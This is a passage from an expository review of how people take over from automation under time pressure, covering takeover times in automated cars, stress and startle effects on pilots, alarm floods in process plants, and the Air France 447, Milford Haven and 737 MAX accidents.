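Zhang and colleagues combined the mean takeover times from 129 studies of cars at Level 2 or higher (at Level 2, the driver has to watch the road throughout). They compared conditions within studies, compared studies with each other, and combined both approaches in a statistical model. In all three analyses, takeover times were shorter when the situation was more urgent, when drivers had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. Handheld devices and visual tasks lengthened takeover times. Age had no consistent effect. Liang and colleagues put the average of the means at 2.72 seconds, with a range from 0.69 to 19.79.

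A driver looking at a tablet can miss a symbol on the dashboard but will probably hear a tone, and she has to put the tablet down before she can grip the wheel. The effect of previous takeovers complicates the research, because many researchers test each participant several times to save money and effort. Their averages include people who have practised within the past hour, while an ordinary driver may not have had a takeover request for weeks.

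Zhang and colleagues also found that the standard deviation of takeover time was high where the mean was high. Gold's results show the same pattern. When the time budget increased from 5 to 7 seconds, the mean time to first braking rose by half, from 2.06 to 3.10 seconds, and the standard deviation nearly doubled, from 0.34 to 0.66 seconds.

A probable reason is that takeover time has a minimum but no maximum. Nobody can look up, grip the wheel and steer in much less than a second, so in a very urgent situation most people take close to the minimum and their times differ little. When conditions add time, people also vary more in what they do before taking over. For example, some finish a sentence first, and some check three mirrors instead of one. Difficulties may also multiply the time that each person takes. If holding a tablet makes everyone take 50% longer, drivers who would have needed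 2 and 4 seconds need 3 and 6, so the gap between them grows from 2 seconds to 3.

An engineer therefore cannot measure the average under easy conditions and add a fixed allowance for slow drivers, because slow drivers need a larger allowance in harder conditions. The slow cases matter most, as with the ten crews and the leaking pipe, and Wintersberger and colleagues suggest judging safety by the maximum or a percentile.

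A more recent meta-analysis of 51 studies contradicts some of these findings. It confirms that alerts help, with takeover times 64.7% shorter when the car issued one. It also associates head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, with times 14.8% shorter. But it associates urgent requests with times 36.7% longer, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that urgency shortened them. It also links each step from free-flowing towards heavy traffic to a 10.8% reduction in takeover time, which it attributes to drivers being more alert. By contrast, in an experiment by Körber and colleagues that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers without another task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

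A single experiment that varies only the traffic is better evidence of traffic's effect than a comparison across studies that also differ in simulators, tasks and drivers. Another reason for caution about such comparisons is that the newer analysis found takeover times 14.3% longer in studies with unequal numbers of men and women. The sex of the other participants is unlikely to slow a driver down, so this result probably reflects other differences between the studies. The conflicting findings on urgency may also be partly due to different definitions, since an urgent-sounding request is different from an urgent situation.

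The same meta-analysis found that shorter takeover times went with harder acceleration, more variable lane position and a moderate increase in crashes. The urgency of the situation causes both the quick response and the bad outcome. A driver 3 seconds from an obstacle has to act fast, and she is more likely to crash because she has so little time, so the correlation does not show that waiting is safer. When the time available is the same, acting sooner leaves more of it for the manoeuvre, provided that the driver still looks first. Takeover time alone is therefore a bad measure of whether a takeover went well, and a manufacturer that shortens it with a more alarming sound may have made the car no safer.

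### How much time is enough

Liang and colleagues reviewed the evidence on how long a time budget needs to be. In the examples they tabulate, researchers recommend 5 to 15 seconds. Part of this variation reflects real differences in the speeds, tasks and hazards used in the experiments, and part reflects which budgets the researchers chose to test. In eight of the eleven studies in the table, the recommended budget is the longest one the researchers tried, or longer still. Researchers who compare 4 seconds with 7 can show that 7 is better, but not the point at which more time stops helping.

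The review proposes to set the budget for each takeover separately:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left after the driver's first action, in which she completes the manoeuvre and steadies the car. Liang and colleagues subtracted average takeover times from the recommended budgets and got a mean buffer of 6.00 seconds, against a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The driver's first action would therefore come less than a third of the way through the budget. The exact length of the buffer is doubtful because the original experiments tested a limited choice of budgets. Li and colleagues tested buffers directly and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that met their preset collision rate.

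Takeover time is hard to predict when its distribution has a long tail, and a car can make only limited use of a prediction. It can delay the request if the driver is alert, but it can't warn a slow driver about an obstacle before its sensors detect it. At 120 km/h a car covers about 230 metres in 7 seconds, 670 metres in 20 seconds and 1.3 kilometres in 40 seconds. If the sensors' range is too short to give the driver enough time, the car has to drive more slowly or be able to bring itself to a safe stop.

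The review also argues that a time budget can be too long. Early requests interrupt people unnecessarily, and a driver who looks up and sees an empty road may take the request for a false alarm and go back to her film. Wintersberger and colleagues similarly expect some drivers to ignore an early request and respond when they choose. Liang and colleagues draw the relationship between budget and outcome as an inverted U, in which results improve as drivers get more time, peak, and then slowly decline.

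Nobody has measured this curve as a whole. There is good support for the rising side and some evidence that it flattens. Wan and Wu, cited in the review, tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds acceptable. The falling side is mostly a proposal, in which comfort and efficiency decline but safety stays high. Yin and Pan found that older participants preferred 45 seconds to 15. Drivers might also treat a 45-second notice that the motorway is ending quite differently from an alarm about an obstacle they cannot see. For sudden hazards, the danger of giving too little time is far better established than the danger of giving too much.

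### From the simulator to the road

Nearly all of these numbers come from simulators, where experimenters can put an accident in front of a distracted driver without hurting anyone. Participants know they are safe and, like control-room crews in a simulator, they expect something to happen. Gold's participants had driven for only about 15 minutes when the request to take over came, and Merat's for at most six before a scheduled switch-off. Many samples are also young, averaging about 25 years old in Lu's experiment and under 28 in Gold's. Most of these differences would make real drivers slower than the participants, although real danger might make them hurry.

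The road data in Liang and colleagues' review seem to suggest the opposite. Favarò and colleagues (2019) collected 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. Each manufacturer's mean takeover time was between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in Zhang's meta-analysis. Four equally weighted means spanning that range would average at least about 1.4 seconds, so the manufacturers with the fastest drivers must have supplied most of the cases.

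Manufacturers' records of this kind do not establish that ordinary drivers respond faster on the road than in a simulator, because they usually come from test drives in which a trained driver is paid to watch the road and be ready to intervene. Such a driver is already paying attention, so a mean response time of about a second is roughly what one would expect. The records also give only response times, so they cannot show whether the driver understood the traffic when she took the wheel. Records from private owners who had been reading or watching films would be a fairer test, especially if they included where the drivers looked and how they steered in the minute after taking over.

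## What acute stress, startle and surprise do to understanding and action

Drivers in a simulator know they can't get hurt, but people in a real emergency may fear for their lives while they are still trying to find out what has happened. In *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance*, a review for NASA, Dismukes, Goldsmith and Kochan (2015) argue that designers of cockpits, procedures and training seem to assume, wrongly, that pilots in an emergency think as well as they would sitting safely on the ground. The assumption is almost certainly wrong, although the evidence on how stress changes thinking is patchier than their warning suggests.

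### From the startle to the explanation

The startle reflex begins within about a tenth of a second of a bang or a lurch. The person blinks, grimaces, hunches the shoulders and bends the elbows. If the threat persists, a general stress response follows, with a faster heartbeat and rapid breathing. The reflex ends almost at once, but thinking can take longer to recover. In Thackray's laboratory work for the US Federal Aviation Administration, people did worse on some information-processing tasks for 17 to 60 seconds after a startle.

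Chen and colleagues measured this effect in their simulator flights. Each of the 26 pilots flew alone while a voice read out a number every 2.5 seconds, and had to click a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. After each of eight flights, the pilots rated how startled and how surprised they had been on scales from 1 to 5. Responses were 49 milliseconds slower for each extra point of startle, so the difference between the lowest and highest ratings would be about a fifth of a second. Having to control the aircraft after an engine failure mattered more. Responses were then 257 milliseconds slower than in a normal take-off, even after allowing for startle and surprise. Chen and colleagues also cite a laboratory study in which startle did no harm and slightly improved performance when the task was demanding.

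Surprise had no significant effect of its own, but this is weak evidence that surprise is harmless. The number task ended 28 seconds after each event, and a pilot can quickly tell that a screen has gone black. Chen and colleagues suggest that their events may have been too simple to require much explaining.

Landman's *Managing Startle and Surprise in the Cockpit* (2019) explains why surprise can last much longer than startle, using a model first published with colleagues in 2017. In Klein's terms, a surprised person remains puzzled until she adapts her frame or switches to another one that explains what she sees. This process, which Landman calls reframing, takes deliberate effort. Stress makes it harder by drawing attention to whatever is most striking and by filling working memory. While the person has no explanation, the threat persists and the stress can grow. An article by Montague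 on this research includes the remark that probably no plane has ever crashed because a pilot flinched. The difficulty comes afterwards, when a highly stressed person has to resolve the mismatch between what she sees and what she expected.

Landman tested part of the model with twenty airline pilots in a moving simulator. They had to recover from a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Although the pilots had practised the recovery just beforehand, they followed the procedure significantly less well when the stall was unexpected. The procedure also required them to push the nose down before levelling the wings, but none of them delayed levelling the wings to do this, whether or not they expected the stall. Since they made this mistake even when they expected the stall, surprise cannot explain it, and a strong habit is the more likely cause.

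An analysis of US incident reports from 1994 to 2013, cited by Diarra and colleagues, found 902 pilot reports of surprise and 134 of startle. Only 37% of the startle incidents involved an intense stimulus such as a loud noise, so many pilots probably write "startled" when they mean surprised. Because crews choose whether to file these reports, the counts are a poor guide to how often either reaction occurs.

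### Narrowed attention

Dismukes and colleagues use a model by the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman. In this model, a person facing a challenge first concentrates on it and may perform better. If she starts to doubt that she can manage it, anxiety takes up attention and memory she needs for the task.

The effect researchers report most often is narrowed attention. In 1970 the psychologist Robert Hockey had people perform a tracking task in the centre of their view while watching for lights that occasionally came on at the edges. In loud noise, they tracked better but noticed fewer of the lights. Noise can distract people without frightening them, so an experiment Weltman and colleagues published in 1971 is more relevant to emergencies. During a simulated dive in a pressure chamber, novice divers' heart rates rose and they rated themselves as anxious. They performed the central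 task as well as before but detected fewer of the lights at the edges.

For the operator with the leaking pipe, the drain pit alarm is the central task, and the storage tank shows only as a light at the edge of her view. If she is frightened, she may deal with the pit thoroughly and never look at the tank.

Dismukes and colleagues point out that Hockey's and Weltman's participants had to switch between two tasks, and that stress may have disrupted the switching rather than narrowed their field of view. The participants would then have stayed with the central task simply because it needed constant attention. Putting the tank level next to the alarm would help an operator whose view has narrowed, but one who struggles to switch tasks may also need a prompt to look at the level.

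In other experiments, stress has made people more distractible. In the Stroop test, people name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed, such as blue for the word "red" in blue ink. Noise made it easier for people to ignore the word in a 1969 experiment by Houston, but thirty years later Keinan and colleagues found that social stress made it harder. Morelli and Burton showed people disturbing photographs and then had them track several moving objects among distracting ones. The stressed participants did worse than a control group, presumably because the distracting objects drew their attention.

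Michael Eysenck and his colleagues offer a theory that covers both kinds of result. A person's goals normally guide her attention, but anything sudden, loud or threatening can also capture it, and anxiety strengthens this capture. Anxiety may improve her focus if the threat is also what she should be working on, but otherwise it makes her easier to distract. The theory can explain both a pilot who stares at one instrument and one who jumps from alarm to alarm, which makes it hard to refute. Dismukes and colleagues conclude, more modestly, that stressed people are generally worse at distributing their attention as the task requires, and that nobody can confidently predict what form this will take in a particular emergency.

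### Less room in working memory

Working memory holds the few things a person is using at the moment. The operator needs it to compare the tank's level now with its level five minutes ago while remembering which displays she has already checked.

Researchers often create stress for memory experiments with the Trier Social Stress Test, a mock job interview in which participants give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of people who appear to be judging them. In 2009 Luethi, Meier and Sandi tested several kinds of memory after 25 minutes of this procedure. The stressed group scored lower than a control group on reading span, a test of how much people can remember while they read. The effect appears to have been modest, and the stressed group did better than the controls on spatial memory.

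Schoofs, Preuss and Wolf had used the same mock interview a year earlier, followed by a task in which people repeatedly compared the current item with one from a few steps back. Stressed participants were slower and less accurate. This gap narrowed over time, roughly as the stress markers in their saliva fell, which strengthens the case that stress was the cause. But Luethi and colleagues ran their memory tests after the interview. An operator has to think while the threat is still present, so stress may impair her more.

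Anxiety is usually thought to impair performance because worries take up working memory that the task needs. If so, people with large working memories should be less affected. Johnson and Gronlund found this when people did two demanding tasks at once. Anxious people with small or average working memories did much worse than calm ones, while those with large working memories were mostly protected. Beilock found the reverse in mathematics, where pressure worsened performance on difficult problems only for people with large working memories, perhaps because they relied on methods that used all of their working memory. It would therefore be premature to use memory tests to select operators who will cope better with stress.

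### Hasty choices and first diagnoses

Stressed people also choose too soon. In a 1987 experiment, Giora Keinan gave college students a multiple-choice test of analogies and threatened some of them with electric shocks. The threatened students often picked an answer before considering all the alternatives, and they went through the alternatives in a disorganised way. Keinan's students were not short of time, whereas participants in most earlier experiments might have hurried only because the source of stress was time pressure.

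If stress itself makes people stop looking too early, giving operators more time may not be enough. An operator with 22 minutes may settle on an answer after two and not use the rest. It is unclear how often this happens in control rooms, because the experiment involved students and word puzzles, while operators have procedures that specify what to check.

People also tend to hold on to their first diagnosis. They adjust a first estimate too little when new facts arrive (anchoring) and look for evidence that supports what they already believe (confirmation bias). Researchers have documented both many times in calm conditions, but Dismukes and colleagues knew of no study in this field that had tested whether stress makes them worse. They thought this likely, because mental shortcuts save effort when attention and memory are scarce.

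Landman's experiments show that a wrong first idea can do harm without much stress. She gave non-pilots a false expectation of which way their aircraft was banking. In one experiment they flew a simulator, and in another they sat in a real aircraft with their eyes closed and felt misleading movements. They then had to level the wings using the artificial horizon, an instrument that shows the angle of bank. Because of the false expectation, some misread the instrument and rolled the wrong way. They did so too quickly to have been overwhelmed by startle or surprise, and sometimes took a considerable time to correct the mistake.

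The operator who suspects the cleaners' hose may be in a similar position. She could make that mistake without being frightened, because a hose is a reasonable explanation for water on the floor. Stress probably matters more a few minutes later, when the cleaners tell her they never used it and she has to think of another explanation.

### Whether moderate stress helps

Many textbooks describe the effect of stress on performance with a curve shaped like an upside-down U. Performance is poor when people are barely awake, best when they are moderately aroused, and poor again when they are highly aroused. The textbooks usually credit this curve to Robert Yerkes and John Dodson's 1908 experiment on mice. *Stress, Cognition, and Human Performance* (Staal, 2004), another NASA review, explains that little of the curve comes from that experiment.

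Yerkes and Dodson taught mice to choose a white doorway over a black one by giving them an electric shock when they chose the black one. They varied the strength of the shock and counted how many attempts each mouse needed to learn. In Staal's summary, stronger shocks made the mice learn faster. When Yerkes and Dodson made the task harder by making the doorways more alike, a medium shock worked best. Later psychologists built the curve on this second result.

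The experimenters did not measure how aroused or stressed the mice were, and later research found that mild to moderate shocks do not always arouse animals. The experiment also tested learning through punishment, whereas an operator in an emergency has to use what she already knows. Psychologists ignored the finding for about half a century, until Broadhurst revived it in 1957 with an experiment in which he held rats under water before letting them swim. The longer he held them, the faster they swam, up to a point. Other writers then relabelled the horizontal axis as arousal, stress, motivation or anxiety, as if these were the same.

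Staal cites reviews reporting that attempts to replicate the 1908 result with various animals repeatedly failed. In 1963, Donald Broadbent found that lack of sleep made people slower but no less accurate, and that noise made them less accurate but no slower. Heat also reduced accuracy, but at the start of a task rather than the end. These differences would be hard to explain if all three simply moved people along one scale of arousal. When Westman and Eden compared the curve with a straight decline in 1996, their results supported the decline. Some later work on drivers does support a curve, with people doing badly when they have too little or too much to do.

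Researchers rarely measure arousal directly, so they can fit almost any result to the curve afterwards by placing participants to the left of the peak if performance improved and to the right if it got worse. This makes the curve of little use for predicting how an operator will perform.

Moderate stress helps with some tasks. Hockey's participants did better at a tracking task in noise. In a study by Al'Absi and colleagues, people who had to speak in public became better at listening to one ear and ignoring the other. Concentrating on a single thing helps with both tasks, and with keeping an aircraft straight after an engine failure. But diagnosis requires people to look around, remember several readings and compare explanations, and stress seems most likely to impair these abilities. Whether stress helps therefore depends at least as much on the task as on the amount of stress.

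### Experts and accidents

Experimenters cannot ethically frighten people as much as a burning engine would, and most of their participants are students doing simple tasks. People in real emergencies, however, are usually experts, and expertise gives some protection against stress. In a simulator study by Stokes, stress worsened the flying of novice pilots but not of highly experienced ones. Both groups declined equally on tasks unrelated to flying, so the experienced pilots were not simply calmer people. Chen and colleagues also found that pilots with more flight hours slowed down less on the number task.

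Practised skills hold up under stress because they need little attention or working memory. However, a pilot in an emergency also has to decide which skill to use and when, and that decision is not automatic. For example, pilots regularly rehearse the immediate response to an engine fire, but where to land depends on fuel, weather and position, so they have to think it through during the emergency.

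Dismukes and colleagues looked for signs of the effects of stress in twelve airline accidents and identified 212 crew errors. Fifty were failures to understand or assess the situation, the largest category. In 36 cases the crew managed competing tasks badly, in another 36 they forgot a required action, and in 30 they communicated poorly. Only 16 were bad decisions, and only 10 were failures in physically carrying out an action. This is roughly what one would expect if stress mainly harms attention and working memory.

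Accidents alone cannot show that stress produced the pattern, because there is no comparison group. Crews also make mistakes on uneventful flights, and some crews face serious faults and land safely. Unless researchers count the errors on those flights in the same way, nobody can tell whether failures of understanding are especially common under stress or are just the most common kind of error in any cockpit. Dismukes and colleagues also could not separate stress from high workload and lack of time. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because they warn in their literature review that the best remedies for stress may differ from those for workload. They write that it largely does not matter for their purposes, since crews face all three together.

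The evidence that stress makes people forget intended actions is also weaker than it first appears. According to the overview of one report, laboratory studies have found this effect, but according to its literature review, nobody had published such a study.

### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, at night and near storms. The captain was resting and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable speeds. French investigators at the BEA used the flight recorders to reconstruct what followed, and published their final report in 2012.

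| Time after disconnection | Events |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust control. One co-pilot takes over. The aircraft rolls to the right, and he steers left and pulls the nose up. The stall warning sounds briefly. |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds. |
| Next half-minute | The nose rises by more than 10 degrees, and the aircraft climbs at up to 7,000 feet per minute. |
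| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again and keeps sounding. The co-pilot selects full thrust and goes on pulling the nose up. |
| About 1 minute | The aircraft reaches about 38,000 feet, stalls and begins to fall. |
| About 1 minute 35 seconds | The captain returns. Soon afterwards the warning stops, although the aircraft is still stalled, because the measured speeds are now too low for the system to accept. |
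| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the sea. All 228 people on board die. |

The crew had less than a minute to prevent the stall, and more time to recover from it. The ice affected the speed readings for only about a minute, so the original fault was gone for most of the fall. The crew never said that the aircraft was stalling.

The recorders captured what the pilots did and said, but not what they heard or believed. The co-pilot first pulled on the controls so soon after the disconnection that startle may well have contributed. He may also have been trying to regain height, because the false speed readings had made the displayed altitude drop by about 300 feet. Startle is a much poorer explanation for why he was still pulling a minute later. The recordings are compatible with three other explanations. He may not have taken in the warning, as the experiments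 on attention would suggest. He may have heard it and dismissed it as another false indication. Or he may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast, in which case raising the nose would have made sense to him.

The news service Inside Science introduced Landman's model as a description of what happens in circumstances like these. The model fits the accident, since the crew apparently never found a frame that explained what they saw. But Landman and her colleagues developed it after the crash, when the accident was shaping research on startle and surprise, so the fit is not an independent test. Other A330 crews had lost their speed readings in cruise before 2009 and kept control of the aircraft. Most of them presumably had not expected the loss either, so surprise alone cannot explain why this crew raised the nose and kept it there.

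## Workload and floods of alarms

The crew of flight 447 had a great deal to read while their aircraft climbed and stalled. A monitoring screen displayed one failure message after another. The French investigators concluded that these messages did not help the pilots to diagnose the blocked probes quickly or to find the right procedure. Pilots faced a similar difficulty in two later crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the subject of the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). (The NTSB is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate.)

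### Why workload peaks when understanding is needed

In an emergency, an operator has to do several kinds of work at once. The operator with the leaking pipe has to work out where the water is coming from while keeping the plant steady. She also has to answer calls from the shift manager and the colleague at the drain pit, and find and follow a written procedure. She could easily do any one of these tasks on its own.

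According to Wickens's multiple resource theory, two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same mental faculties. An operator can watch a gauge while she listens to a colleague, but she can hardly read a procedure while she listens, because both tasks use language. Diagnosis requires both her eyes and her memory, so almost any interruption disrupts it. If the telephone rings while she is comparing the tank level with the level five minutes ago, she may forget the earlier figure and have to look it up again, which delays her beyond the length of the call.

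Diagnosis is also the easiest task to put off. An alarm sounds until the operator silences it, a caller waits for an answer, and a procedure has a next step, but nothing prompts her to ask why a full circuit is draining a tank. If she starts with the most insistent demands, she will leave the diagnosis until last, even though everything else she does depends on it.

The NTSB cites NASA research by Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, who found that emergencies take extra effort partly because they are stressful and partly because pilots rarely practise for them. Several alerts at once can overload a pilot and, like acute stress, narrow the pilot's attention, so the pilot responds late or in the wrong order.

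### Time pressure as a ratio

Time pressure can be expressed as a ratio:

time pressure = time required ÷ time available

When the ratio of time needed to time available exceeds 1, the operator cannot finish in time. Suppose she needs 14 minutes to deal with the leak without interruptions and has 22 minutes, a ratio of 0.64. If 40 alarms arrive and she spends 10 seconds silencing and reading each one, they add 6 minutes 40 seconds and raise the ratio to 0.94. Two one-minute telephone calls then raise it to 1.03, so she finishes too late even though none of the interruptions was difficult.

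The ratio uses the same two quantities as the time margin but can rank situations differently. A 10-minute task with 15 minutes available and a 55-minute task with 60 minutes available both have a margin of 5 minutes, but their ratios are 0.67 and 0.92. The longer task is probably riskier, because a 10% overrun would use up the whole margin, whereas the shorter task would have to overrun by 50%. Takeover times in cars also varied more where their mean was higher, which is a reason to look at the ratio as well as the margin.

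An average ratio can hide a peak. If five minutes' worth of work arrives in the first three minutes, the ratio for those minutes is 1.67, however quiet the rest of the period is. The operator then has to postpone or drop something.

The ratio also describes the time pressure she is under, which may differ from the pressure she feels. While she believes the cleaners left a hose running, she sees no deadline and may feel no pressure.

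### What measures of workload miss

Researchers most often measure workload with a questionnaire. The best known is the NASA Task Load Index, in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. It is cheap and suits almost any job, but people usually fill it in afterwards, when they no longer clearly separate a short peak from the rest. If the operator's workload was 95 out of 100 for three minutes and 30 for the other nineteen, the average was 39, which looks comfortable. Asking her during the emergency would catch the peak, but it would also give her one more thing to do.

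Experimenters can instead add a small second task and see how well people do it, as Chen and colleagues did with their number task. Slower answers suggest that the main task leaves less spare capacity. The method shows changes in workload from moment to moment, but the second task adds work, and a person under real pressure may sensibly ignore it.

Heart rate, pupil size and brain activity can be recorded without interrupting the operator, but changes in them are hard to interpret. Pupils widen under a heavy workload, but also in dim light. Heart rate rises with both workload and fear, so a racing pulse cannot show whether an operator has too much to do or is frightened.

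A crew's performance matters most, but it is a late indicator of overload. The crew can keep performing well by working harder until it has no more effort to give, so an observer who looks only at results would see little sign of strain before then.

Low workload is poor evidence that an operator understands the situation. An operator who has wrongly settled on the hose as the explanation would report little effort, answer extra questions promptly and keep a steady pulse while dealing competently with a spill that hasn't happened. These measures could all miss her mistake.

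### How one fault becomes a flood

The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. A single fault can cause a flood because a plant's systems depend on each other and each has its own alarms.

Suppose the crack in the invented plant suddenly widens, so the controller can no longer replace the lost water. The alarm counts below are also invented.

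| Time | What happens | New alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The level in the circuit falls, and the flow from the storage tank reaches its maximum. | 2 |
| 30 seconds | Protective devices stop the four circulation pumps. Each pump has an alarm for stopping and another for low flow. | 8 |
| 40 seconds | The reactor shuts down automatically. | 6 |
| 1 minute | The equipment that used the reactor's heat stops. Pressures, flows and temperatures leave the ranges that engineers set for a running plant. | 35 |
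| 2 to 3 minutes | Some readings hover near their limits, so their alarms clear and return again and again. | 30 |

After three minutes the operator has 81 new alarms. The alarm for water in the drain pit, her only direct sign of the crack, is 81 lines down the list. She still needs to find the leak, because a reactor keeps giving off heat after it shuts down and needs water to carry that heat away.

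Reading the list in order of arrival might not lead her to the cause. Temperature sensors react more slowly than flow sensors, and some faults have no alarm, so an effect can appear on the list before its cause or without it. Many of the 81 signals also don't meet IChemE's definition. A message that a pump has stopped is useful when the plant is running, but after an automatic shutdown the pump is supposed to stop, and the operator doesn't need to respond.

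### How many alarms are too many

Most of the limits on alarm rates that process plants use come from Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a British-based industry body, and from the American standard ISA-18.2. Publication 191 is now in its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024). EEMUA's established recommendation for normal operation is an average of less than one alarm every 10 minutes, though one or two are still manageable. IChemE, drawing on both documents, gives more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes as an example of a flood, which ends when the rate drops below five in 10 minutes.

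Emerson, a maker of control systems, publishes typical targets and the levels at which a plant should take action.

| Measure, for one operator | Target | Action needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per 10 minutes | 1 to 2 | more than 3 |
| Average alarms per day | fewer than 288 | more than 432 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 10 |
| Share of 10-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | below 1% | above 5% |

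The daily figures are the 10-minute averages scaled up to a day, so they are not a separate test. A plant could meet the 1% target in the last row and still have an alarm flood in every real emergency. A year contains 52,560 periods of 10 minutes, so the target allows more than 500 of them to be in flood, and a serious emergency lasting three hours would account for only 18.

The evidence for the exact numbers is weaker than their wide use suggests. Ten alarms in 10 minutes leaves one minute for each. Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, considers that rate possible for short periods if the alarms are simple, such as one that tells the operator to start a spare pump, but not for many periods in a row. This estimate is sensible, but a count is a crude measure because three alarms that need diagnosis can take longer than ten that don't. In mid-2000s benchmarking of 37 operator consoles in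 refineries and petrochemical plants, about a third averaged less than one alarm per 10 minutes in normal operation, and about another quarter averaged one or two. Plants can evidently meet the limit, which gives it some support, but the data don't show that operators begin to fail just above it.

### The Milford Haven refinery

The best-known flood of alarms came before the explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. In *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, summarises its investigation. A thunderstorm upset several parts of the refinery that morning, but operators kept one unit running. The outlet valve on one of its vessels was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into the vessel and escaped through the pressure relief system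 into the flare system, which burns off waste gas and could not cope with so much liquid. About five hours after the storm first disturbed the plant, a pipe in the flare system failed, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

In its full investigation report, HSE counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or 25 a minute, for two operators. If the two had shared them equally, each would have had less than 5 seconds to notice an alarm, understand it and act on it. HSE concluded that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective.

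The alarm flood was only part of the problem. The operators had hours before those 11 minutes to find out that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it. The false valve indication would have misled them even if the alarms had come one at a time, and the control panel graphics gave no overview of the process that might have exposed it. HSE also found that people tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms would have improved the operators' chances, but it is hard to say by how much.

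Engineers also cannot use Milford Haven to decide where to set the limit, because its final alarm rate was about 25 times the usual threshold for a flood. Nobody could have kept up with that rate, whether the true limit is 10 alarms in 10 minutes or 40.

### The 737 MAX crashes

Far fewer alerts can cause trouble in a cockpit. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots move the same surface to trim the aircraft, so that it holds its attitude without them pushing or pulling on the control column.

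MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. It lowered the nose when either of two sensors measured too high an angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. Pilots could stop or reverse this movement with trim switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS lowered the nose again 5 seconds later. Two cutout switches between the pilots disconnected the electric trim.

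On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. As the aircraft lifted off from Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall. The left-hand speed and altitude readings disagreed with those on the right, and the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose for 10 seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and MCAS activated again about 5 seconds later. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which would have kept MCAS inactive. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS activated more than 20 times in 6 minutes. The crew countered each activation, but only partially for the last few. The aircraft crashed about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

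A different crew had flown the same aircraft the day before with the same faulty readings and shaking control column. After countering several nose-down movements, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain turned the trim off with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and then left it off for the rest of the flight. The crew worked through three checklists and landed safely using the manual trim wheel.

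On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, its left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees more than the right one. The control column shook, speed and altitude readings disagreed, and a general caution alert came on. MCAS lowered the nose for 9 seconds, and the captain only partly reversed the movement. After a second activation, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still out of trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling to stay level. About half a minute before the impact, the recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the switches were on again. MCAS then activated once more and the nose dropped. All 157 people on board died. The flight had lasted about 6 minutes, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

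### What Boeing tested and assumed

Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would respond if MCAS activated by mistake, moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the heavier column and notice the nose going down. Boeing did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the pilots did not face a shaking column or conflicting speed or altitude readings.

Boeing told the NTSB that it had focused on the response to the movement, whatever its cause. This is somewhat reasonable, because the cutout switches are the right remedy in either case. But the cause determines what else the pilots see and hear, which affects how easily they recognise that they need the switches.

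Boeing based its assessment on four assumptions, which it used for all its models and which were consistent with FAA rules and guidance:

- Pilots readily recognise a movement they did not command and can counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to relieve heavier control forces, for example by trimming.
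- Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised.

On this basis Boeing classified the failure as "major", which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic" and brings less demanding safety requirements.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, traces the assumed 4-second response to FAA guidance for test flights. Under this guidance, test pilots delay their response to a malfunction, often by 1 second for recognition and 3 seconds for reaction. Manufacturers seem to have assumed that any pilot would respond correctly within those 4 seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, or a little over 1 degree in 4 seconds, which Boeing expected pilots to overcome. At that rate, the first activations in the two accidents, which lasted 9 and 10 seconds, would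 have moved it about 2.5 degrees.

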